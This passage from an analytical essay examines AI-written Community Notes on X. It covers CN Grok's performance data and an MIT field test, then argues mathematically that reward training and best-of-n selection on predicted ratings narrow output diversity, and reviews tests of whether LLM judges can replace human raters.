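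On a random 10% of posts, the Community Writer could submit notes by both CN Grok and an ordinary Grok model, which would allow a comparison of the two. Miller and colleagues do not report one. Outsiders would also find it hard to build their own version, because X prohibits using its API or content to train or fine-tune a foundation model.

### Results for June 2026

Miller and colleagues froze the system's code and models from 2 to 29 June 2026 to measure its performance. During that time, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of Helpful notes with only 22% of all ratings. Its Helpful notes received 55% of all views of Helpful notes, partly because it is fast. It was first on 60% of the posts where both it and another writer proposed a note, excluding posts where it later deleted its own.

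The table shows how much the screens remove from the four feeds. Each figure is a number of posts, and each percentage is the share kept from the previous column.

| Feed | Posts in feed | With a draft | With a submitted note | With a Helpful note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 (28.4%) | 206 (10.5%) |
| Large | 64,627 | 41,922 | 12,496 (29.8%) | 988 (7.9%) |
| XL | 181,702 | 69,857 | 14,124 (20.2%) | 1,361 (9.6%) |
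| XXL | 682,889 | 76,787 | 8,981 (11.7%) | 946 (10.5%) |

On the largest feed, the Community Writer submitted a note for only 11.7% of the posts for which it had a draft. Posts there are far less likely to merit a note than posts on the smallest feed, but the stricter screening evidently made up for this, since submitted notes succeeded equally often on both feeds.

The Notable Post Model did much of this filtering. It let through 17.1% of the posts in the largest feed. The feed contained 73.4% of all posts on X that received a Helpful note from a human writer before this screen, and 55.8% after it. The model thus removed about five-sixths of the posts in the feed but kept about three-quarters of those that received a Helpful note from a human writer.

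In addition, 29% of the ratings on the Community Writer's notes went to notes that reached Helpful status, compared with 17% for top human writers. X reserves the title of top writer for people with a lifetime hit rate of at least 4% and at least ten more Helpful than Not Helpful notes, and only 3.5% of the human writers active in June held it.

This is a fair measure of how efficiently the system uses volunteers' time, but a poor measure of how well it writes. A note withdrawn after four ratings takes up only four ratings, while a failing note by a human writer may stay up and collect dozens. Part of the gap between 29% and 17% therefore comes from withdrawing failing notes early. The designers also caution that they compared the Community Writer with all other AI writers as a single group and did not adjust for cost or for the feeds each writer used.

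The number of notes reaching Helpful status each day grew by 86.0% from just before the launch to September 2026. That figure covers human and AI writers together. X's staff calculated both it and the June results, but much of the underlying data is public. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the R Street Institute, a think tank, found the same pattern across 24 AI accounts from September 2025 to March 2026. Raters supplied 304 ratings for every AI note that X displayed and 908 for every human note it displayed.

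### A field test with a separate AI writer

Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker of MIT ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and reported the results in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. The test was independent in that they built the writer and analysed public data. But both had co-written the 2025 proposal with X staff, and they thank three members of the Community Notes team for discussions.

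One language model searched the web and X, and another decided whether to write a note and drafted it. The second model rejected 29.0% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and 6.9% for lack of evidence. The pipeline checked links and length and used ClaimOpinion, but it did not have a series of rejectors like the Community Writer's. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

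Raters of every viewpoint preferred the AI notes. The table gives the average share of Helpful ratings per note:

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Even so, only 13.07% of the AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. An AI writer has to wait until enough users have flagged a post, while a volunteer can write immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. The typical AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the typical human note, and the penalties in the bridging algorithm hold down the scores of notes with few ratings.

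Their checks support this explanation. When they kept only notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, 21.6% of AI notes and 22.8% of human notes reached Helpful status, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But that comparison covers only 190 AI notes.

The AI notes' advantage in ratings also shrinks when they are compared with human notes on the same posts. About half of the posts had no human note, so the averages in the table cover partly different posts. When the same person had rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71.0% of the time, the AI note was rated higher 15.8% of the time, and the human note 13.2%. Li and Bakker also recalculated the helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, and the AI notes averaged 0.21 against 0.18 for the human notes. But in a comparison of the platform's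 own scores that gave every post equal weight, the AI note scored higher only 46.4% of the time. The AI notes were probably about as good as human notes on the same posts, and perhaps slightly better.

The R Street Institute found that 18.0% of AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes across the whole platform. But in Li and Bakker's sample, where the human notes were on posts that users had already flagged, human notes also succeeded 18% of the time. Much of the AI writers' apparent lead probably comes from the posts they work on. If so, predicting which posts people want notes on may matter more than predicting which wording they will like.

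The raters' complaints suggest the same. Of the raters who gave an AI note less than full approval, 36.6% marked it as not needed, compared with 25.7% for human notes on the same posts. The AI writer often took jokes, satire or personal opinions literally and corrected them. It did better than people on sourcing and neutral language.

### Whether a filter also decides

One objection is that a filter also makes decisions. Across the four feeds in June, the Community Writer had drafts for about 195,500 posts and submitted notes for about 37,600. The screens blocked roughly four-fifths of the posts with drafts, though these totals count some posts more than once because they appear in more than one feed. People never had the chance to approve the notes drafted for the blocked posts. A critic could fairly say that the models made most of the decisions and the raters made the rest.

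The designers answer that the screens can withhold a note but cannot publish one. Ratings by contributors, Miller and colleagues write, "remain the sole mechanism that allows notes to show broadly on X". The screens can discard only the Community Writer's own drafts, much as a human writer abandons a weak one. Anyone else can still propose a note on the same post, and volunteers can write about any post. The designers also argue that the community guides the screens, because its requests fill the feeds and its past ratings train the models.

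They could add that submitting every note would overload the raters, as Li and colleagues warned, and chance would then determine which notes got enough attention.

The argument that people still make the decision is convincing when it comes to publication. Only about 9% of the posts for which the Community Writer submitted notes ended up with a Helpful one, so passing the screens is far from a guarantee of publication. Human raters have also caught plain errors. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes an AI note, written months into Donald Trump's second term, that treated his presidency as having ended in January 2021 and that raters kept from appearing.

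The same article describes a case in which requiring raters' approval did not stop a false claim from spreading. Another AI writer proposed a note claiming that a video of an October 2025 protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz posted the false claim and later deleted his post. A note can do harm before raters reach a verdict, which is a reason to do some screening before submission.

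*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* describes an election fact-checking bot whose developer still approves each note before submission. Even with this check, it reports, accurate and neutral corrections may fail with raters. A filter that predicts approval will learn to discard such notes too, because it saves raters time by predicting their judgments, including the poor ones.

The comparison with a human writer's abandoned drafts is weaker when one writer produces so large a share of the notes. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI accounts had written 50.3% of the notes visible in the first three weeks of May 2026, and Indicator criticized the shift of power to a few hobbyists and researchers. Keith Coleman, who leads the product at X, replied that people clearly value the AI notes. The June figures suggest that Indicator was wrong about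 who holds that power, since a single system run by Coleman's team accounted for 52% of Helpful notes. The notes that system doesn't submit affect coverage far more than those any volunteer holds back. X also uses ClaimOpinion when granting access to the API, so X's prediction of what people will like affects which outside AI writers can take part.

Some filters are also much easier to check than others. When the Notable Post Model wrongly skips a post, another writer may succeed there, so the mistake shows up in the data. The designers could therefore measure the fall from 73.4% to 55.8%. A rejector's mistakes don't show up this way because raters never see the drafts it discards, and Miller and colleagues report no trial in which raters saw a random sample of them. The Deletion Model raises a similar problem after publication, since three or four early raters can get a note deleted before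 others have rated it.

R Street Institute would extend filtering by sending raters first to notes by writers with a good record. Among AI notes with a verdict, 88.8% were Helpful. The think tank applied each writer's own success rate to 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings, and projected that if those notes got enough ratings, the share of AI notes on display would rise from 18.0% to 37.7%. This is almost certainly too optimistic. Volunteers may skip notes they do not find helpful, so notes with few ratings are probably worse than average. Many would also never reach a verdict because raters would disagree about them. Prioritising proven writers might still save time, but the designers' defence of their filter would not apply. Their filter screens only the Community Writer's own drafts, whereas a queue ordered by past success would push newcomers' notes to the back before anyone had rated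 them.

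## The case that optimising for predicted ratings narrows the output

People may have the final say on every note, but they can choose only among the notes that writers submit. Li and colleagues warn that language models that learn what passes the bridging algorithm may converge on a single bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. That would make Community Notes sterile to read, and it could crowd out volunteers who write in a more expressive or nuanced way. Li and colleagues see the volunteers as a partial safeguard, because volunteers would keep writing in their own styles. The safeguard has since weakened, because a single AI writer now produces about half of the notes shown.

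The warning is a prediction made before X admitted its first AI writer, and it is not based on an experiment. It applies most directly to the training method that the same paper proposes.

### How RLCF would work, and why it could make notes bland

Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback would reward a writing model for a draft's expected intercept, i_n, which would be calculated from the predicted ratings of various types of user, as in Supernotes. Those predictions would draw on the whole Community Notes population, whereas the preferences used to train language models often come from a small group of labellers. Li and colleagues would also let raters explain their ratings in free text, so that a model could revise a note immediately and learn from the comments later.

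A reward based on the intercept favours notes that both sides approve of, but Li and colleagues expect that a naive version that only maximises the predicted score would quickly find "a safe, bland optimum".

They do not spell out the mechanism, but the bridging formula suggests one. Suppose a plainly worded note would get an average rating of 0.8 from each side, and a sharper version would raise one side's average to 0.9 and lower the other's to 0.5. If we simplify the score to the midpoint of the two averages minus μ, and μ is 0.17, the plain note scores 0.63 and the sharper one 0.53. Both clear the threshold of 0.40, so X could display either, but training a model on the score favours the plain one. Because no rating can exceed 1, sharpening a note that both sides already like can raise one side's average only a little but can lower the other's a lot.

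Prediction probably adds to the push towards familiar writing. Suppose a new way of framing notes has an even chance of averaging 0.9 or 0.5 with raters. The best estimate is 0.7, so training favours a familiar style with an estimate of 0.8. The model then stops using the new style, and nobody finds out whether raters would have given it 0.9. For this reason, Li and colleagues want training to encourage experiments as well as refine what already works.

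Losing variety in tone matters little in a fact-check, and the bridging algorithm exists partly to encourage a neutral tone. It would be more serious if models stopped trying different evidence or different ways of explaining what is wrong with a post. A preference for plain notes also does not explain why a model would write almost nothing else, so that part of the case rests on the mathematics of reward training.

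### The optimum of reward training

Let r(y) be the score of a text y, π_ref(y) the probability that the starting model writes it, and π(y) the probability that the trained model does. Training with a KL penalty maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where the sums run over all possible texts. The ideal solution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, solve for the score, which gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Put this into the first line, and π_ref cancels:

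J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on the trained model, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. J is therefore highest when π equals π*. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, teaching material on reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives the same derivation in one step and notes that it holds only when training includes the penalty. Training with the penalty amounts to matching the fixed target π*, so how varied the output can be depends on how widely π* spreads its probability.

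For two texts A and B, Z cancels as well:

π*(A)/π*(B) = (π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) · e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If the scores come from a Bradley–Terry reward model and a share p of raters prefers A to B, then e^(r(A) − r(B)) equals p/(1 − p). So the final odds of A over B are the starting odds multiplied by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the starting model writes A and B equally often. With β = 1, the trained model matches the raters' odds and writes A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, its odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so it writes A 98% of the time. The table gives the share of A for other levels of rater support, with the same starting model.

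| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.01, a 51 to 49 split among raters produces nearly unanimous output.

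### What this does to minority preferences

Slocum and colleagues derive the same result and interpret it through social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. A proportional rule would give A 60% of the output, and a majority vote would give it 100%. Training with the usual β produces output close to the majority-vote result, even though the reward model's scores reflect how many people disagreed.

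One of their examples is a survey question about the best way to reduce income inequality. 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If pairwise choices follow those shares and the starting model gives each answer equal probability, a model trained at β = 0.1 gives the minimum-wage answer about 99.996% of the time, even though 45% of people chose something else.

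The result also applies to non-political disagreements. Slocum and colleagues argue that a trained model would pick one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if people hardly care which. Under the formula, raters must favour one synonym overall for this to happen, because a perfect tie leaves the starting odds unchanged, but at β = 0.01 a very slight preference is enough.

Amplifying the majority's preference is sometimes right. In HH-RLHF, the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagree 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is thought to be random error. If 60% of raters pick the accurate note and 40% pick the inaccurate one because they misread it, a model shouldn't produce the inaccurate note 40% of the time. Amplification does harm when the minority has a real reason for its preference, and a Bradley–Terry score doesn't distinguish such a preference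 from an error.

RLCF would change the reward but keep the exponent, in which the reward is divided by β. The plain and sharp notes in the earlier example scored 0.63 and 0.53, a gap of 0.10. If a model began by writing both equally often, training on those scores would make it write the plain note 52% of the time at β = 1, 73% at β = 0.1, and all but about once in 22,000 times at β = 0.01. The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, so a value that preserves variety with one predictor can destroy it with another. Li and colleagues do not propose a value. The jury in Supernotes had an average error of 0.09, so at β = 0.01 a model could almost stop using a style because of a score difference no larger than that error. Bridging lets both camps of raters influence which style scores higher, but it does nothing to keep the lower-scoring style in use.

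### Where the fault lies

Researchers who accept the formula still disagree about which part of training to blame. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty because it does two jobs at once. One can split it as

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y)·log π_ref(y)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability. The entropy term rewards variety, and the remaining term rewards staying with texts that the starting model finds likely. Both have the same weight, β. A developer who lowers β so that the model can learn new behaviour also lowers the reward for variety, perhaps without meaning to.

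This criticism of the penalty's design is fair, but the pressure to narrow exists even without the penalty, because a model would then get the highest average score by always writing the top-scoring text.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore put the blame on maximising the average score itself. In their view a KL penalty only opposes a pressure that the average creates. The average weights each outcome's score by the outcome's current probability, so outcomes that a model already produces often get larger updates. For a simple model with one adjustable number per outcome, they prove that

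d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

where p_i is the probability of outcome i and a_i is its advantage, meaning its score minus the current average. Suppose a model writes note A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. A and B both score 1 and C scores 0, so the average is 0.8 and A and B each have an advantage of 0.2. The right-hand side is then 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04. A gains on B although they are equally good, and the larger A's lead becomes, the more its head start counts.

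Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that has two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by seven. They trained a model with GRPO, a common method that scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts, and added a bonus for entropy. The model found both destinations early, but by the end nearly all its attempts went to the one with 35 routes. A model might similarly come to favour a style of note that it can phrase in many ways over one that it can phrase in only a few.

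Their claim that collapse is inevitable is too strong. If A, B and C all scored 1, every advantage would be zero and nothing would change. The drift also slows as C becomes rare, because A and B then score barely above the average. A KL penalty gives training a single optimum, in which A and B keep their starting ratio to each other.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem is that optimum itself, not how training reaches it. They find that under common settings, even a perfectly trained model, with unlimited computing power and good data, would often write only one kind of good answer. With β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, an answer that scores 0.1 higher becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as one that was equally likely before training.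 Better algorithms cannot help in that case, because they only bring the model closer to the same narrow optimum.

GX-Chen and colleagues also reject a popular explanation, defended by Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, that diversity falls because of the direction in which training measures the divergence between the model and its target. The usual direction penalises a model heavily for producing texts that the target excludes but only lightly for omitting texts that it includes, so the model may settle on one part of the target and neglect the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this happens when a model is too simple to match the whole target. A flexible model can match all of it, and the shape of the target then matters more than the direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) even credits the usual direction with letting a model learn a new task without disturbing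 what it already knows. However, a model can keep its range of knowledge while its answers to any one request become more alike.

### What happens to equally good texts

The explanations differ most clearly when two texts have the same score. In the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues analyse, training doesn't change the ratio between them, whatever the value of β. If the starting model wrote one of them 15 times as often as the other, the trained model does too. Sinha and colleagues predict that training increases the ratio in favour of the more common text.

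In an experiment designed to show something else, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. Across a range of values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Training that merely preserved the starting model's proportions could produce this result only if that model had hardly ever written 2, and it could not produce a run that settled on 2. Something else in training must also have contributed.

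Chance is a plausible cause of the narrowing. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, calculate that GRPO on average preserves the proportions of equally correct answers but does nothing to restore them after a disturbance. Because each training step uses a limited sample, the proportions drift at random until one answer or a small group takes over. STaR, which trains a model on its own correct answers, makes the most common one take over completely. DPO, which learns directly from pairs without a separate reward model, tends to even out the probabilities. The theorem covers only these three methods.

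The two papers reach different results for equal scores because they model a training step differently. Sinha and colleagues use ordinary gradient ascent, in which a rare outcome's number moves slowly. In the other paper's model, how much one answer grows relative to another depends only on the difference between their scores. A real language model fits neither description exactly, because its texts share billions of parameters and a change that favours one text affects many others.

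Limited sampling can also put rare texts at a disadvantage before any drift begins. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses a setting in which only sampled correct answers receive a reward. If one correct answer has a starting probability of 20% and another has 2%, the model will miss the first in 20 attempts about 1% of the time and the second about 67% of the time. Training cannot reinforce an answer that was never sampled, a problem the paper calls selection bias. The paper also describes a "reinforcement bias", by which likelier answers gain more probability, but a larger gain need not widen the ratio between two answers. If training triples both probabilities in this example, they rise by 40 and 4 percentage points, and the ratio between them is still ten to one.

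The selection bias carries over to predicted ratings. A reward model could score any note, but during reinforcement learning it scores only the notes the writer produces.

### Narrowing without training

Best-of-n selection can make the published texts more alike without training. Suppose a model writes in two styles equally often, and the predictor always scores style A slightly above style B. The kept draft is in style B only if all n drafts are. With three drafts, the Community Writer's maximum per model, that happens 12.5% of the time. With 16 drafts, it happens about once in 65,000 selections.

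Best-of-n selection uses only the ranking of drafts, so a tiny gap in predicted scores affects the choice as much as a large one. KL-penalised training with a large β would barely respond to a tiny gap. Best-of-n can therefore make a rare feature dominate the output. If 5% of drafts contain a certain phrase and the predictor consistently scores them above the rest, choosing the best of three drafts raises the phrase's share of selected drafts to 14%, and choosing the best of 100, as Supernotes did, raises it to 99.4%.

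Real predictors are less consistent. If some drafts in style B outscore some in style A, B is selected more often, and if both styles have the same distribution of scores, selection leaves their shares unchanged on average. Selection affects the output only while the developer uses it, unless the developer also trains the model on the selected texts. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret this filtering and training as building a concentrated target distribution and then teaching the model to match it.

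### Conditions under which the arguments fail

The formula preserves variety only in a weak sense. Since e^(r/β) is never zero, every text that the starting model could write keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is sound, but under its definition any nonzero probability counts as variety. When 80% of raters prefer A and β is 0.1, B keeps a probability of about one in a million, so readers will almost never see it. GX-Chen and colleagues count an outcome as varied only if all the high-scoring texts have a high probability, which is closer to what a reader would notice.

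A large β preserves variety in that stronger sense. With Bradley–Terry scores and a starting model that gives both texts equal probability, β = 1 reproduces the split among raters, and a higher value makes the split more even. But the model then learns less from the ratings and keeps producing more of the texts that raters dislike. Staying close to the starting model also cannot make the output more varied than that model's.

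Training can broaden the output when the starting model is lopsided. Suppose it writes A 90% of the time and B 10%, and 60% of raters prefer B. By the formula, a β of about 0.18 gives the two equal shares. At β = 0.1 training overshoots, and the model writes B 86% of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the general rule that when the better-scoring of two texts starts out rarer, exactly one value of β balances that pair. A developer with thousands of possible texts cannot balance every pair with a single value.

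Equal scores remove the pressure to narrow the output at the optimum, though chance can still reduce variety along the way. Exact ties are common when the reward only records whether an answer is right, but rare when a neural network predicts a rating to many decimal places. For Community Notes, a developer could create ties by giving the same reward to every note whose predicted score clears 0.40, since X requires a note to pass that threshold and a higher score doesn't improve its status. The plain and sharp notes would then get the same reward. RLCF as proposed rewards the expected intercept itself, so it would keep favouring the higher-scoring note after both had passed.

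The derivation also assumes that each text has a fixed score, whatever else the model writes. A reward for variety breaks this assumption, because the tenth note in the same style scores lower than the first. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar prove that with a suitable diversity term, training has a single, stable optimum that spreads probability over several good answers. Li and colleagues' suggestion of rewarding stylistic novelty has the same aim, so their warning applies to naive RLCF, not to every version of it.

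Developers may also stop training well before an optimum, which leaves the model closer to its starting point. Some train without a KL penalty, so π* does not describe their goal. Without details of how X trained CN Grok, outsiders cannot tell which of these analyses fits it.

Finally, the mathematics concerns the different texts a model might write for one request, while Li and colleagues fear sameness across a whole platform. A model that always wrote the same note about a given post could still produce a varied collection if the predictor gave higher scores to different qualities on different posts. Notes across the site grow alike when the predictor rewards the same qualities everywhere, and ClaimOpinion may well do so, because it scores notes on every subject by whether they address the post's claims and avoid opinion. But those criteria restrict tone far more than evidence, so the notes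 could come to sound alike while still differing in their facts and sources.

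## How well models predict ratings when people disagree

Reward training treats the predicted scores as correct. If they are wrong, a writing model narrows its output towards texts that people do not prefer, and a predicted vote misrepresents the person it replaces. The high average agreement between models and people that supporters of predicted ratings cite can hide poor predictions on texts that people disagree about.

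Suppose ten people rate each of 100 notes as helpful or unhelpful. They are unanimous on 80 notes and split six to four on the other 20. A model that always predicts the majority's answer matches 92% of the 1,000 ratings but gets all 80 dissenting ratings wrong. If the raters were unanimous on only 20 notes and split on 80, the same model would match 68%. Community Notes is closer to the second case, since about four-fifths of the human-written notes with enough ratings still lack a verdict.

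A model's accuracy on divisive texts should also be compared with people's. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed about a quarter of the time. Where three or four agreed, an LLM judge's agreement with the winning label was 0.80 on a two-way judgment and 0.38 on a graded scale. Where only two agreed, it was 0.76 and 0.34. The people's own agreement fell much further, from 0.69 to 0.47. A low score on divisive texts may therefore mean either that the model is poor or that nobody could do much better.

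### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test that compares a model against human annotators. The test requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts that they have all labelled.

Suppose the annotators are Ann, Bob and Carol. The researcher sets Ann's labels aside and checks, text by text, whether the model or Ann comes closer to the labels from Bob and Carol. The researcher measures closeness by the share of the other annotators who gave the same label if the labels are categories, or by the size of the typical error if they are numerical ratings. The model's advantage probability is the share of texts on which it does at least as well as Ann, and Ann's is the share on which she does at least as well as the model, so a tie counts for both.

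The model beats Ann if a paired t-test shows, at the 5% level, that

model's advantage probability > Ann's advantage probability − ε

The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The researcher repeats the comparison for Bob and Carol and corrects for running several tests at once. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. Because of the allowance, the model can pass even if it does somewhat worse than the people it would replace.

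Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only four of the models could process images. The table shows the results for prompts that contained no examples. Agreement is the share of matching labels between pairs of annotators, or the correlation (r) between their ratings.

| Task | Annotators | Agreement among annotators | Models that passed |
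|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 33% | 2 of 6 |
| Judging emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 69% | 2 of 6 |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 66% | 0 of 6 |
| Identifying frames in climate articles | 4 trained | 79% | 5 of 6 |
| Identifying sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 86% | 5 of 6 |
| Rating summaries | 3 experts | r = 0.74 | 0 of 6 |
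| Rating the quality of prompts | 13 trained | r = 0.41 | 2 of 6 |
| Inferring a restaurant review's star rating | 10 crowd workers | r = 0.67 | 6 of 6 |
| Scoring features of skin lesions | 6 trained | r = 0.77 | 2 of 4 |
| Describing abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | not comparable | 1 of 4 |

GPT-4o passed on the word pairs despite matching the majority label on only 38% of them, because the human raters rarely agreed with each other either. It failed on the chatbot comparisons, the closest of the ten tasks to what a reward model does, even though it matched the majority on 68% of them.

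Results also varied within a task. All the models passed when rating the colours of skin lesions but did poorly on their shape. Most passed when rating the coherence and relevance of summaries but failed on fluency and consistency. Adding four worked examples to the prompt improved most models' results, and two models then passed on summaries overall.

Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge of categories, by their test's measure, always predicts the majority vote. This is a serious limitation for Community Notes. In the earlier example of a one-sided note, such a judge would answer "helpful", like the three raters at +1. If that answer replaced the vote of the one rater at −1, the bridging algorithm would count approval from both sides, and the note's score would rise from 0.20 to 0.70. They also offer a variant for subjective tasks that takes minority opinions into account,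 but passing the standard version does not justify replacing voters whose disagreement the algorithm needs.

### A revised test with newer models

The original test assumes that the same people label all the texts. Volunteers on X choose what to rate, so they rarely all rate the same texts. The test's three designers and their colleagues removed this requirement in a new version, presented in *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026).

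The software repeatedly draws a sample of texts and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's label. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, before and after the replacement. The model passes if, with 95% confidence, disagreement (one minus alpha) grows by less than 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, for example, it must fall by less than 0.04.

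Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard step-by-step reasoning prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35.3%). With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95 (47.3%). Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. It also raised agreement on summary ratings from 0.60 to 0.65, on a dataset where no model had passed in 2025 without worked examples. The tests differ, so this is only a rough sign of progress.

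The task still mattered more than the model. Under the standard prompt, every model passed on restaurant reviews and none passed on hate speech or persuasion. On persuasion, alpha among the human raters was 0.31, and replacing one of them with a model lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.18. Models passed on other datasets where people agreed less, so low human agreement cannot explain the failure on persuasion.

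Passing the test means little when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fall below that threshold, so a reward model could pass on those tasks without having learned much about what people like.

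Passing also doesn't show that a model represents everyone. DICES-350, a dataset on the safety of chatbot replies, records the annotators' age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all annotators, but only one, Gemma 3 12B, passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. Requiring 13 passes is stricter than requiring one, and an unusual sample of Latinx annotators could have made all three models fail, so the result does not prove a general bias. But it does show that a pooled test can hide a mismatch. *Whose Gold?* (2026) likewise warns that differences between annotator pools are large on individual items and that small leaderboards hide them.

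In 49 of the 71 cases where a model passed the test, the panel with the model agreed more than the people alone had. Such uniformity is a drawback in a simulated jury, as with the near-unanimous agents of Costabile and colleagues. For tasks where disagreement matters, Omar and colleagues propose a stricter version of the test that also fails a model for making the panel too uniform.

### When people and models find the same texts hard

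The best evidence for replacing human raters with models comes from Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the texts without discussing them, and 13 language models and 165 crowd workers followed the same written instructions.

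Apart from one older model, the language models agreed with the three coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another, and more often than the crowd workers did. The models tended to disagree with one another on the same texts that the coders disagreed about. Clearer instructions increased agreement among people and between people and models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a human label should not automatically take precedence when a model gives a different one.

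This is a fair challenge to studies that count every difference from a human label as an error. But the coders shared a discipline and designed the study, so they may agree with each other more than outsiders would, or in different ways. GPT-5.5 also helped write the instructions that it and the other models followed. The researchers partly address that concern by repeating the analysis with detailed original instructions from three studies.

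Applying the result to helpfulness ratings is harder. A coder deciding whether a speech mentions military threats can consult a definition, and a better definition settles some disputes. But a left-leaning and a right-leaning rater may both understand a note and still disagree about whether the post needed it. A simulated jury also has to predict who will reject a note, as well as whether people will disagree about it. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) draws a similar distinction in its title, and cites work by Ni and colleagues in which language models generally struggled to predict disagreement across several tasks.

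Models can also fail where people agree. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* used GPT-5.5 to classify volunteers' suggestions for improving AI drafts, and compared its labels with those of two human coders on 100 suggestions. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| What the label describes | Between the two coders | GPT-5.5 and first coder | GPT-5.5 and second coder |
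|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of the suggestion | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Evidence it offers | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| How actionable it is | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The two coders almost never disagreed on whether a suggestion was actionable, so ambiguity in the text can't explain GPT-5.5's low score there. But the coders had developed the categories together and talked through their disagreements, while GPT-5.5 had only the written prompt. Part of the gap may be knowledge that the coders never wrote down. Volunteers on X also share unwritten standards, such as when a joke needs a correction.

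### Several good answers

Many tasks have more than one good answer, and a predictor used to train or screen a writing model has to recognise them all. High average agreement with people is weak evidence that it does. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 between an LLM judge and people who checked replies for specific violations, close to the 0.76 between the people themselves. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) found a kappa of about 0.8 between judges and people on whether answers to riddles were correct. But the judges wrongly rejected 25% to 29% of the answers that people accepted as valid but different from the expected answer, compared with about 5% of those that people had labelled simply correct.

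A writing model trained on these verdicts would learn to avoid unusual answers even though people accept them. Adding a second judge would not help much, because the two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. The judges' disagreements were more informative, because people disagreed about an answer's correctness 27% of the time when the judges disagreed, compared with about 3% when the judges agreed.

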